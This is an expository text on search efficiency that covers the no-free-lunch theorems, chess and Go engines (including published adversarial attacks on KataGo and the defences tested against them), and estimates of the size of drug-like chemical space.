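This is because when all functions are equally likely, the scores already seen carry no information about the remaining ones. For example, with four candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions. Any method that makes no random choices will get the scores 0, 0, 1 in its first three tests on exactly two of those functions. The theorem counts only tests of new candidates, not the computing needed to choose them.

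Igel and Toussaint proved that when some functions are likelier than others, the result holds if and only if any two functions with the same scores in a different arrangement are equally likely. Searching for a random key with a yes/no test meets this condition, because every function has a single "yes" that is equally likely to be anywhere. The score that counts correct bits fails it, because almost every shuffle of those scores among the strings produces a function that doesn't count the correct bits of any target.

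### Why most practical problems escape the theorem

The condition fails under very weak assumptions. Igel and Toussaint show that it fails for any set of equally likely functions in which neighbours' scores never differ by the full range of scores. Its failure guarantees only that some method beats another by some measure, and the advantage may be tiny.

Compressibility gives a broader reason to expect structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A typical function that assigns 0 or 1 to every 20-bit string has no description much shorter than the full list of about a million values. Fewer than one such function in 10^29 has a description even 100 bits shorter than that list. An average over all functions therefore mostly reflects functions with almost no pattern, whereas problems that arise in practice usually come from processes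 with short descriptions.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on machine-learning data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and the labels shrank far too much to be random. They also found that the language model GPT-3 assigns higher probability to simple number sequences, and that even untrained networks of the same type do too. A general-purpose learner can therefore do well on many real problems, because both are biased towards simplicity. These results concern predicting labels, though, and search is harder.

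In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) studied search when simpler functions are more probable. Some search methods then do better than others, but the average number of tests needed to find the best candidate still grows in proportion to the size of the search space. This is because a function with a single marked candidate is very simple, and so relatively probable. Describing it takes only a fixed phrase plus the candidate's address, which is 20 bits for a 20-bit string, but finding the candidate takes about half a million tests on average. The constant of proportionality may be tiny, so the result doesn't rule out large gains in practice. But it shows that a problem can have a short description and still be hard to search, and key search is the clearest example.

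Physics supplies a more specific kind of simplicity. Neural networks with millions of parameters can handle images, even though an arbitrary function of a megapixel image would take more numbers to specify than there are atoms in the universe. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) explains this partly by locality (things directly affect only what is near them), symmetry (for example, a law is the same everywhere), and the tendency of equations in physics to multiply only two to four variables together.

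A microphone recording of air pressure at n successive moments illustrates the effect. If the formula for the probability of a recording involves products of at most two pressures, it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, or about 500,000 for 1,000 moments. If only neighbouring moments interact, the number falls to a few thousand. If the same rule also applies at every moment, three coefficients are enough.

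Lin and colleagues used locality to explain how networks can represent functions, but it has a similar effect on search. If a candidate's score is a sum of local interactions, changing one part alters only a few terms, much as in an NK landscape with small K, so the searcher can learn something about similar candidates from earlier tests. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity can disappear when an observer sees only some of the variables or a scrambled version of them, and note that cryptographers deliberately seek random-looking patterns. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that simple equations are only part of the explanation, because recognising a dog from its pixels depends on more complicated statistical regularities. That criticism doesn't affect the case against uniform averaging, but it weakens any attempt to predict from physics alone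 which problems will be easy.

Wolpert and Macready stress that to exploit a problem's structure, a searcher has to know what the structure is, not just that it exists, and choose a method that uses it.

### What the measures miss

Landscape measures depend on how the candidates are encoded, even when the candidates and their scores stay the same. In ordinary binary, seven is 0111 and eight is 1000, so two adjacent numbers differ in all four bits. A score that varies smoothly with the number can therefore have a rugged landscape when the search method flips single bits. Gray code avoids this by giving consecutive numbers strings that differ in only one bit.

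They also depend on the moves a method makes. Jones (1995), in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, summed this up as "one operator, one landscape", where an operator is a way of producing new candidates from old ones. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, built an example in which the measure and the method don't match. The score rewards long runs of identical bits and is almost unrelated to the number of bits that differ from the best string, so fitness-distance correlation suggests that the problem is hard. But a genetic algorithm that cut pairs of strings at a random point and swapped their ends solved the 24-bit version in all 200 runs, after 56,300 tests on average, a saving of about eight bits. At 50 bits, only 41% of runs succeeded, but the saving is about 28 bits even when each failed run is counted at its limit of two million tests. When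 Altenberg measured distance by the number of cuts and swaps needed to reach the best string, the correlation predicted the result correctly.

A measure may miss structure of a kind it wasn't designed to detect. Parity equations, for example, specify whether certain groups of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. A system of them can look random when searched by hill climbing, yet ordinary algebra solves it quickly. No general test can settle whether structure is present, because nobody can verify that a long string has high Kolmogorov complexity. A billion zeros encrypted with AES would look random by any of the measures above, although a short program and a 128-bit key can reproduce the output. Evidence that a search is unstructured is therefore provisional unless the lack of structure is part of the problem's definition, as it is for an ideal black box.

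### Landscapes for learned methods

Researchers have begun to study search by language models in similar terms. *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (2025) examines how these models search for new optimisation algorithms, and *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines how programs converge when a language model repeatedly revises them.

Defining the landscape is harder here than for strings of bits. A program's neighbours are the versions the model is likely to write when asked for an improvement, so a new model or even a new prompt changes the landscape. Altenberg's preferred measure, evolvability, is the probability that a new candidate scores higher than those it came from. It suits this kind of search better than fitness-distance correlation because researchers can estimate it during a run without knowing the best answer or defining a distance.

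Savings can also be measured in bits for learned methods, provided the baseline is clear. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) cites GEPA, in which a language model reflects on earlier attempts and rewrites its instructions. GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning, which adapts a model by rewarding successful attempts, while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. That is a saving of up to five bits over another learned method. The saving over random guessing would be larger if reinforcement learning already beats guessing.

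## How do chess programs play so well without searching the whole game?

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how many games a program would have to examine to play perfect chess by trying everything. Hsu (2013) sets out the calculation in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10^3 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, so there are about (10^3)^40 = 10^120 possible games. With 35 moves per position, closer to the true average, the total is about 10^123.

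Many of these games reach the same positions through different sequences of moves. After five moves by each player, there are 6.9 × 10^13 possible games but only 8.5 × 10^10 possible positions. A program that keeps a table of the positions it has already examined can skip most of the repeats.

### Counting positions by sampling

Nobody could list all the legal positions, so Tromp estimated their number from a random sample. He built a larger set of 8.7 × 10^45 candidates that was certain to contain every legal position, and numbered them so that a program could turn any number into its position. He then drew two million numbers at random. For each position, Peter Österlund's software, with help from other people, produced either a game that leads to it or a proof that no such game exists. After a small correction for positions with more than one number, about 5.5% of the candidates were legal,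 which gives an estimate of 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions.

The method depends on starting from a set that is not far larger than the set of legal positions. Each square can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives 13^64 or about 2 × 10^71 arrangements. Fewer than one in 10^26 of those is legal, so a sample of two million would almost certainly contain no legal positions. *On the number of chess positions* (Österlund, 2022) estimates that checking 100 million positions, enough for one more digit of precision, would take a 24-core computer about 100 days.

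Almost all legal chess positions would never arise in a sensible game. If pawns could not promote, there would be at most about 4 × 10^37 positions, fewer than the number of AES-128 keys. The rest of the 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions include promoted pieces, often several extra queens, rooks, bishops or knights.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a way to choose a move without searching to the end of the game. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches at that depth. It then works backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest.

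The score comes from an evaluation function, which in Shannon's version mostly adds up the values of the pieces, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on. The score is misleading in the middle of an exchange, so the program has to search further until the captures are over. Otherwise it works well enough, because a player who is a rook ahead wins in most continuations. One evaluation therefore gives information about a huge number of games that the program never examines, whereas testing a nearly correct cipher key gives no sign that the correct key is close.

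Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with far fewer evaluations. Suppose the program has found a move for White that keeps the game level. It then examines a second move and finds that the first reply it checks wins a rook for Black. The second move is already worse than the first, whatever else Black could play, so the program can skip Black's other replies.

A program can establish a position's value without examining every line of play. To show that White can get at least that value, it needs to consider only one good move for White at each turn, but every possible reply by Black. With b moves per position and a depth of d, counting each player's moves separately, this means b^(d/2) final positions. Showing that Black can stop White from getting more takes the same number, with the roles reversed. The total is about 2b^(d/2) instead of b^d. For b = 35 and d = 10, the number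 of final positions falls from 2.8 × 10^15 to about 10^8, a saving of 25 bits with no loss of accuracy.

The program only gets the full saving if it examines the best move first in every position. With moves in random order, the number of final positions would be closer to b^(3d/4), or about 4 × 10^11 in this example. Programs can't identify the best move in advance, but they estimate it well by searching to a shallow depth first and using the results to order the moves for a deeper search. They also try captures early, along with moves that worked in similar positions elsewhere in the search.

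### Looking less closely at unlikely moves

Shannon also distinguished programs that examine every line of play to a fixed depth from programs that follow only promising lines. Modern chess engines combine the two. They search moves that come late in the ordering less deeply, and repeat the search at greater depth only if the result is surprisingly good. Engines also check whether a player could skip a turn and still have an excellent position. If so, they usually assume that a real move would do at least as well and look no further. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts can cause an engine to miss the best move.

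The table shows how far the effective branching factor has fallen. Laskos's *Branching Factor of top engines* measured how much the node count of the four older programs grew from one depth to the next. The Stockfish 17 figure is calculated from node counts in Stockfish's *Useful data* using the definition given earlier, so it isn't strictly comparable.

| Method or program | Effective branching factor |
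|---|---|
| Every legal move | 35 |
| Alpha-beta pruning with perfect ordering | 6 |
| Crafty 8.11 (about 1995) | 4.1 |
| AnMon 5.10 (about 1999) | 3.0 |
| Shredder 6 (2002) | 2.5 |
| Stockfish (November 2014) | 1.6 |
| Stockfish 17 (2024), to depth 49 | 1.5 |

Stockfish 17 reached depth 49 from the starting position after examining 357 million nodes. Stockfish 10, from 2018, needed 338 times as many, and searching every line to that depth would take about 5 × 10^75 nodes. But the depth is nominal, since the engine cuts most lines short, and searching fewer moves per position would be worthless if the engine did it by discarding good moves.

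Laskos tested this by matching Komodo 8, a leading engine of 2014, against AnMon 5.10, which was about 15 years older. With both limited to depth 8, Komodo won 46 games, lost 36 and drew 18, although it examined about 49 times fewer positions (17,000 to AnMon's 830,000). With equal time, Komodo scored 99.5 out of 100. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcuts, because Komodo was also much stronger at a depth of one, which suggests that other improvements also contributed.

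### What learned evaluation adds

For decades programmers wrote and tuned evaluation functions by hand. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network in September 2020, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki, version 16 removed the hand-written function. In test matches between releases, version 12 gained about 170 Elo points over version 11, more than any other release from 8 to 15. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%.

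The network has to be fast because the engine uses it on over a million positions a second. After each move, the engine recalculates only the parts of the network's first stage that the move affects. When Stockfish developers switched this shortcut off, the engine slowed by almost half and lost about 68 Elo points.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared both of Stockfish 15.1's evaluation functions with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with a much larger neural network. When Leela was limited to 400 nodes per move, Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes to play equally well with its neural network and about 4.1 million with its hand-written function. Stockfish's small network therefore reduced the search by a factor of 50, or 5.7 bits, and Leela's larger one reduced it by a further factor of 200.

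The savings are smaller when measured in computing time. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports that the hand-written function ran about twice as fast as the small network, and that Leela examined positions about a thousand times more slowly than Stockfish. Leela's extra factor of 200 therefore doesn't make it faster overall. The same test found that Stockfish 13's network reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 16 at long thinking times, so the gain also depends on the version and the conditions.

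Even a good evaluation benefits from search. If Leela plays the move it recommends, its assessment of the game should hardly change. Fluri and colleagues expressed these assessments on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The assessment changed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions when Leela examined one node, in 0.2% with 400 nodes, and in 0.03% with 3,200.

### Playing without search

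In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess with no search during the game. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores. To play, the network scored each legal move once and the program chose the best. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorized positions can't explain how well it played, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

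Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, obtained stronger play with much less computing. The table gives their results from a tournament between programs.

| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Ranks all moves in one pass | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer | Scores the position after each legal move | 2466 | 152 billion |
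| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Scores each legal move | 2299 | 427 billion |

Part of the improvement comes from fitting the network to the geometry of chess. The older network processes the board as a line of text, which places opposite corners far apart even though a bishop can move between them in one turn. Chessformer treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and adjusts the links between them to suit the position. In small-scale tests, this added 83 Elo points over a simpler way of encoding each square's location.

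Neither network searches during a game, but both learned from the results of search. Chessformer's training games came from a version of Leela that examined 600 nodes per move. Scoring the training moves for Ruoss and colleagues took 8,864 days of computing time, spread over many machines. If the scoring covered a million positions per second, it examined nearly 10^15 positions in total. That is only about one for every 10^30 legal positions, so the network learned rules that apply far beyond its examples.

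Search also makes these networks stronger. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, the rating of one of Leela's networks rose from 2418 to 2858 when it could search 400 nodes per move. When Monroe and colleagues put Chessformer into the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 Elo points. Versions of Leela with the new design beat Stockfish to win several online tournaments.

### More computing, smaller gains

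*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) quotes ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from the Computer Chess Rating Lists of 19 April 2026. No human has reached 2900 in over-the-board tournament play. The gap is only a rough guide because, as the Stockfish developers warn, ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. For example, the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues had two ratings on the same website, one against people and one against programs, that differed by almost 600 points.

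Engines don't need much search to beat people. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* estimates that Stockfish 13 could match a top human with fewer than 100,000 nodes per move, which a modern computer can search in a fraction of a second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second.

Beyond that level, extra computation helps less and less. In matches between copies of the engine Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 nodes per move added 303 Elo points. Doubling it from 128,000 to 256,000 added 136, and doubling it from two million to four million added 79. Each doubling adds roughly the same depth, but extra depth changes the chosen move less often when the search is already deep.

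Some of the flattening comes from the rating scale, because strong engines usually draw when they start from a balanced position. At a time limit of about a minute per game, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 72 points from balanced openings, but by 164 from openings that favoured one side. In the lopsided games, Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as much thinking time to keep up, so three years of better methods improved play about as much as four doublings of computing time.

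### Playing well and solving the game

Solving chess would mean proving whether perfect play from the starting position leads to a White win, a Black win or a draw. A strong engine's output isn't a proof, because its shortcuts and its evaluation can both be wrong.

For positions with few pieces, programmers have found exact answers by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game. The program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the unmarked ones are draws. Captures and promotions lead to different sets of pieces, so the program needs the results for those sets first.

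Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. *Lichess' Op1* puts the number of legal positions at 4.2 × 10^14 with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, about 90 times as many. Full eight-piece tables are not expected, but around the start of 2026 Lichess released partial ones, made with the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky, for positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. Neither pawn can promote until a capture reduces the position to seven pieces, so a program can build these tables without first building all the other eight-piece tables.

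The partial tables take up 63 tebibytes and hold 5.0 × 10^14 positions. They cover only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that occur in real games.

Exact knowledge of endgames adds little to playing strength. Six-piece tables added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 11, but less than three to Stockfish 15. But the seven-piece tables contain a forced checkmate that takes 549 moves, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and no engine plays it correctly without the tables.

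Researchers have also proved the outcomes of games larger than these endgames. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, is a draw. They combined endgame tables with a forward search from the starting position, using about 10^14 calculations. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported a computer proof that Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, is also a draw, after searching roughly 10^18 positions. Both proofs could skip most positions for the same reason that alpha-beta pruning can. To show that a player can draw, it's enough to find one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

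In both games, the exponent fell by about a third. If the same were true of chess, a proof would involve about 10^30 positions. A million processor cores, each examining 1.3 million positions a second, would need about 24 billion years. Two games are too few to make this estimate reliable, and chess may well be harder. Captures are compulsory in checkers and an Othello game lasts at most 60 moves, while a chess game can go on for hundreds.

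The result of chess under perfect play is still unknown. Most experts expect a draw, but nobody has proved even that White can avoid losing. Shannon pointed out that this would be easy to prove if players could pass. White would play a winning first move if there was one and otherwise pass, leaving Black in the same position with the colours reversed and so without a winning move either. The argument needs no search, but it fails under the real rules because players must move even when every legal move makes their position worse.

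## How did programs master Go, and what do their blind spots show?

Go has far more legal positions than chess, and mathematicians know the exact number. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. A position is therefore legal if every group touches at least one empty point. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, counted about 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions, or 1.2% of the 3^361 ways to make each point empty, black or white.

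### Counting without listing

On a 2 × 2 board, anyone can list the 81 arrangements and find that 57 are legal. A program can do the same for a 5 × 5 board, but a 6 × 6 board takes over 10,000 times longer. Tromp and Farnebäck instead used dynamic programming, which solves each recurring part of a problem only once.

Their program fills the board point by point, column by column, and keeps only the information that can still affect legality. It treats two partly filled boards as a single case if the border of the filled part has the same colours in both, the same border stones still lack an empty neighbour, and those stones are connected in the same way. Any legal way to complete one of these boards also completes the other, so the program records only how many partial boards each case covers. At each new point, it works out which case follows if the point is empty, black or white, and adds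 up the tallies.

The full board has between 2.5 × 10^11 and 3.6 × 10^11 cases at each step, after merging those that differ only by a swap of colours. Over 361 points, the method computes roughly 10^14 tallies instead of counting 10^170 positions one by one. This works because the filled part affects the rest of the board only through its border.

Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for working out who wins. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who wrote the leading open-source Go program, says that Go has been rigorously solved only on boards up to 5 × 5, or possibly 5 × 6. He thinks no existing computer could solve even a 7 × 7 board.

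### Why chess methods fell short

A Go position has about 250 legal moves on average, compared with 35 in chess. With alpha-beta pruning at its best, searching ten moves ahead takes about 10^8 evaluations in chess and 2 × 10^12 in Go. At a million evaluations a second, that is under two minutes for chess and 23 days for Go.

Go also has no simple evaluation function like adding up the values of chess pieces, so faster computers alone would not have closed the gap. All stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may stay unclear for dozens of moves and depend on stones on the far side of the board.

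In the mid-2000s programmers found a partial substitute. Their programs played the game out many times from the same position with quick, mostly random moves, and counted how often each side won. Monte Carlo tree search directed more of these play-outs to the moves that had done best so far. Programs using it reached the level of strong amateurs, but professionals still beat them easily.

### AlphaGo's two networks

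AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks to this kind of search. The policy network, trained to predict the moves of strong human players, gives every legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few of the 250. The value network, trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself, estimates each player's chance of winning from the position alone. One evaluation by this network replaces many of the play-outs that were previously needed, although the first versions of AlphaGo still averaged its estimate with the result of a play-out.

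The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. On each pass, the program walks down the tree, and at every position it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average result of earlier passes through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of passes through the position, n is the number through that move, and c is a constant. When the walk reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and updates the averages along the path. Go programmers call each pass a visit. After a set number of visits, the program plays the most visited move.

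Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 visits. A move with a policy probability of 50%, 80 visits and an average result of 0.55 scores 0.61. A move with a probability of 20%, four visits and an average of 0.50 scores 0.90, so the program examines that move next. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% gets a bonus of only 0.01, and the search may never examine it. Skipping such moves saves a great deal of work, but the program can miss the best move if the policy network wrongly gives it a low probability.

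AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented later in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. It used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it had no play-outs. Its training relied on the fact that a network plays better with search than without it. The program played itself using search, then DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. Each improved network made the next round of searches stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

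Wu's program, KataGo, learns in the same way but far more efficiently. Wu says that DeepMind deliberately left out improvements specific to Go. For example, each layer of the network in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, combined information only from nearby points, so the network needed many layers to relate a fight in one corner to the stones in another. KataGo's network can also combine information from the whole board within one layer.

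Volunteers have supplied much of the computing for KataGo. By mid-2026, its training site listed 95 million training games and 4.7 billion rows of training data. If each row is a different position, that is about one for every 4 × 10^160 legal positions. Like the chess networks, KataGo's must therefore have learned rules that apply far beyond its examples. But almost all those examples came from games KataGo played against itself, so they include few of the kinds of positions that KataGo would avoid.

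### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses, and it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions with longer searches as it improved.

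The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program and found a more serious weakness.

The second attacker makes a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring's stones form one large group, which the attacker can capture by filling the empty points next to it. KataGo has time to prevent the capture, but it misjudges the danger and plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

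This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

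More search is a weak defence because KataGo uses the same network to evaluate the positions at the end of each line. If the network makes the same mistake in nearly all of them, averaging over more positions doesn't remove the error. The search corrects the error only if it goes deep enough to reach the capture.

According to Wu, the network relies on rules of thumb that fail for rings. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. An eye is false if the opponent can cut off and capture part of the group around it. A common rule treats an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This usually shows whether the surrounding stones are connected. But in a ring, they can be connected the long way round, so an eye that looks false may be real. Rings were very rare in KataGo's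 training games, and the network evaluated them as if they were ordinary groups.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have used the attack against several other leading programs.

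### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

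In one defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals.

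The table gives the results of attackers that the researchers trained against each defended network.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
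| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from capturing one in return, which revives a group that the attacker seemed to have lost.

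The defences did make attacking harder. The last attacker in the arms race needed 26% as much computing as the network it faced. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5%, but its win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched with 4,096 visits. In each round, the defended network learned to win more than 95% of its games against the previous attacker, but it did not learn a general rule about rings. Small changes to the ring's size or the stones inside it let a new attack work, though a human would find the variants about equally easy to handle.

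KataGo's usual results measure its average performance on positions that arise when both sides try to play well. An attacker can choose other positions, which comes closer to testing the worst case. The network has learned real structure, since it evaluates billions of unfamiliar positions correctly, but its training gives no guarantee for positions of a different kind. Alpha-beta pruning, by contrast, reduces the search without reducing accuracy in any position.

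The attackers had an unusual advantage because they could practise endlessly against an opponent that never changed. Such practice might also expose weaknesses in a human champion. But Pelrine's wins against a bot that the team did not run show that the attack works without that advantage. Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of ring positions correctly after training on more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because groups can interact in too many ways for the examples to cover them all.

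KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misread fights with the same number of play-outs. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that switching to transformers will be enough to stop these attacks, although their transformer was weaker than KataGo's and had a much shorter training run.

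### What two stones are worth

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. Shin began each game with two stones already on the board. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. The third game had little fighting, and Shin won it by 11.5 points.

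According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin started the third game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Programs like KataGo learn to make such estimates by playing against themselves, so the figure mainly describes games between equally strong players. Shin lost one of three games from the same kind of start.

If the lead was also 18.5 points in the second game, KataGo recovered 14 points in that game and seven in the third. Shin therefore lost less than a tenth of a point per move on average, after allowing for KataGo's own mistakes. This is only a rough measure, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety. Still, it suggests that the difference in skill is small in points, though it would be decisive in an even game because small losses add up and strong players seldom give back a ten-point lead.

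The match also gives a rough minimum for the distance between human and perfect play. A perfect player would do at least as well as KataGo, so Shin would probably need at least two stones against a perfect player. Professionals used to guess that they would need about three. KataGo can still improve, since its developers estimate that each doubling of speed adds about 150 to 250 Elo points in games between its own networks. But those ratings can't be converted into a distance from perfect play, which is unknown on a full-sized board.

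PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had already done so with cyclic attacks. A single number of stones can't express KataGo's strength. It gave the world's best player two stones and still won a game, but Pelrine could give it nine and win by steering it into forming a ring of stones.

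## How are drug candidates found among 10^60 possible molecules?

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. A molecule that fits the pocket can block an enzyme or switch a receptor on or off. Researchers usually start by choosing a target protein, then look for molecules that bind to it. A hit is a molecule that passes a first laboratory test of binding or activity, and the hit rate is the share of tested molecules that pass.

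### Where the estimates come from

The figure of 10^60 comes from a footnote in a 1996 review by Regine Bohacek and colleagues. *Estimation of the size of drug-like chemical space based on GDB-17 data* (Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek, 2013) explains roughly how it arises. There are about 10^23 ways to build a chain of 30 atoms from carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur, and about 10^40 ways to add branches and rings. The product is 10^63, which some chemists quote instead. Polishchuk and colleagues consider the figure too high, because in many of these structures atoms would collide or bonds would be badly strained.

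Their own estimate starts from GDB-17, a database that a computer compiled by generating molecules systematically and discarding unstable ones. According to *Enumeration of 166 Billion Organic Small Molecules in the Chemical Universe Database*, it contains 166.4 billion molecules of up to 17 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Polishchuk and colleagues fitted a curve to the counts for one to 11 atoms:

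log₁₀ M = 0.584 · N · log₁₀ N + 0.356.

Here M is the number of molecules with N atoms. Oral drugs rarely weigh more than 500 daltons, which corresponds to about 36 atoms. For N = 36, the formula gives 10^33 molecules. Counting molecules separately when they differ only in their three-dimensional arrangement raises the total to about 10^36.

The two estimates differ by even more than 27 powers of ten when compared at the same molecule size. For 30 atoms, the limit in the 1996 estimate, the formula gives only about 10^26 molecules. Much depends on which structures count as realistic. For 17 atoms, the formula gives about 4 × 10^12 molecules, over 20 times as many as GDB-17 contains, because GDB-17 uses extra filters above 11 atoms. Extending the curve from 11 atoms to 36 is also a long extrapolation.

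Chemists can order only a tiny part of this space. Enamine, a Ukrainian supplier, keeps a few million compounds in stock and offers to make far more on demand, usually within three to four weeks and with a success rate above 80%. The table's stock figure comes from Enamine's *Chemspace platform enables exploration of chemical space on a trillion scale*, and its catalogue sizes come from BioSolveIT's *REAL Space* and *Tool of the Month* (2026).

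| Set of molecules | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enamine's stock | 4.7 × 10^6 | Already made |
| REAL Space, October 2026 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 161 reactions and 211,806 building blocks |
| GDB-17 | 1.7 × 10^11 | Computer enumeration up to 17 atoms |
| xREAL Space, July 2026 | 4.4 × 10^12 | Make-on-demand catalogue |
| Polishchuk and colleagues' estimate | 10^33 | Extrapolation to 36 atoms |
| Bohacek and colleagues' estimate | 10^60 | Rough count up to 30 atoms |

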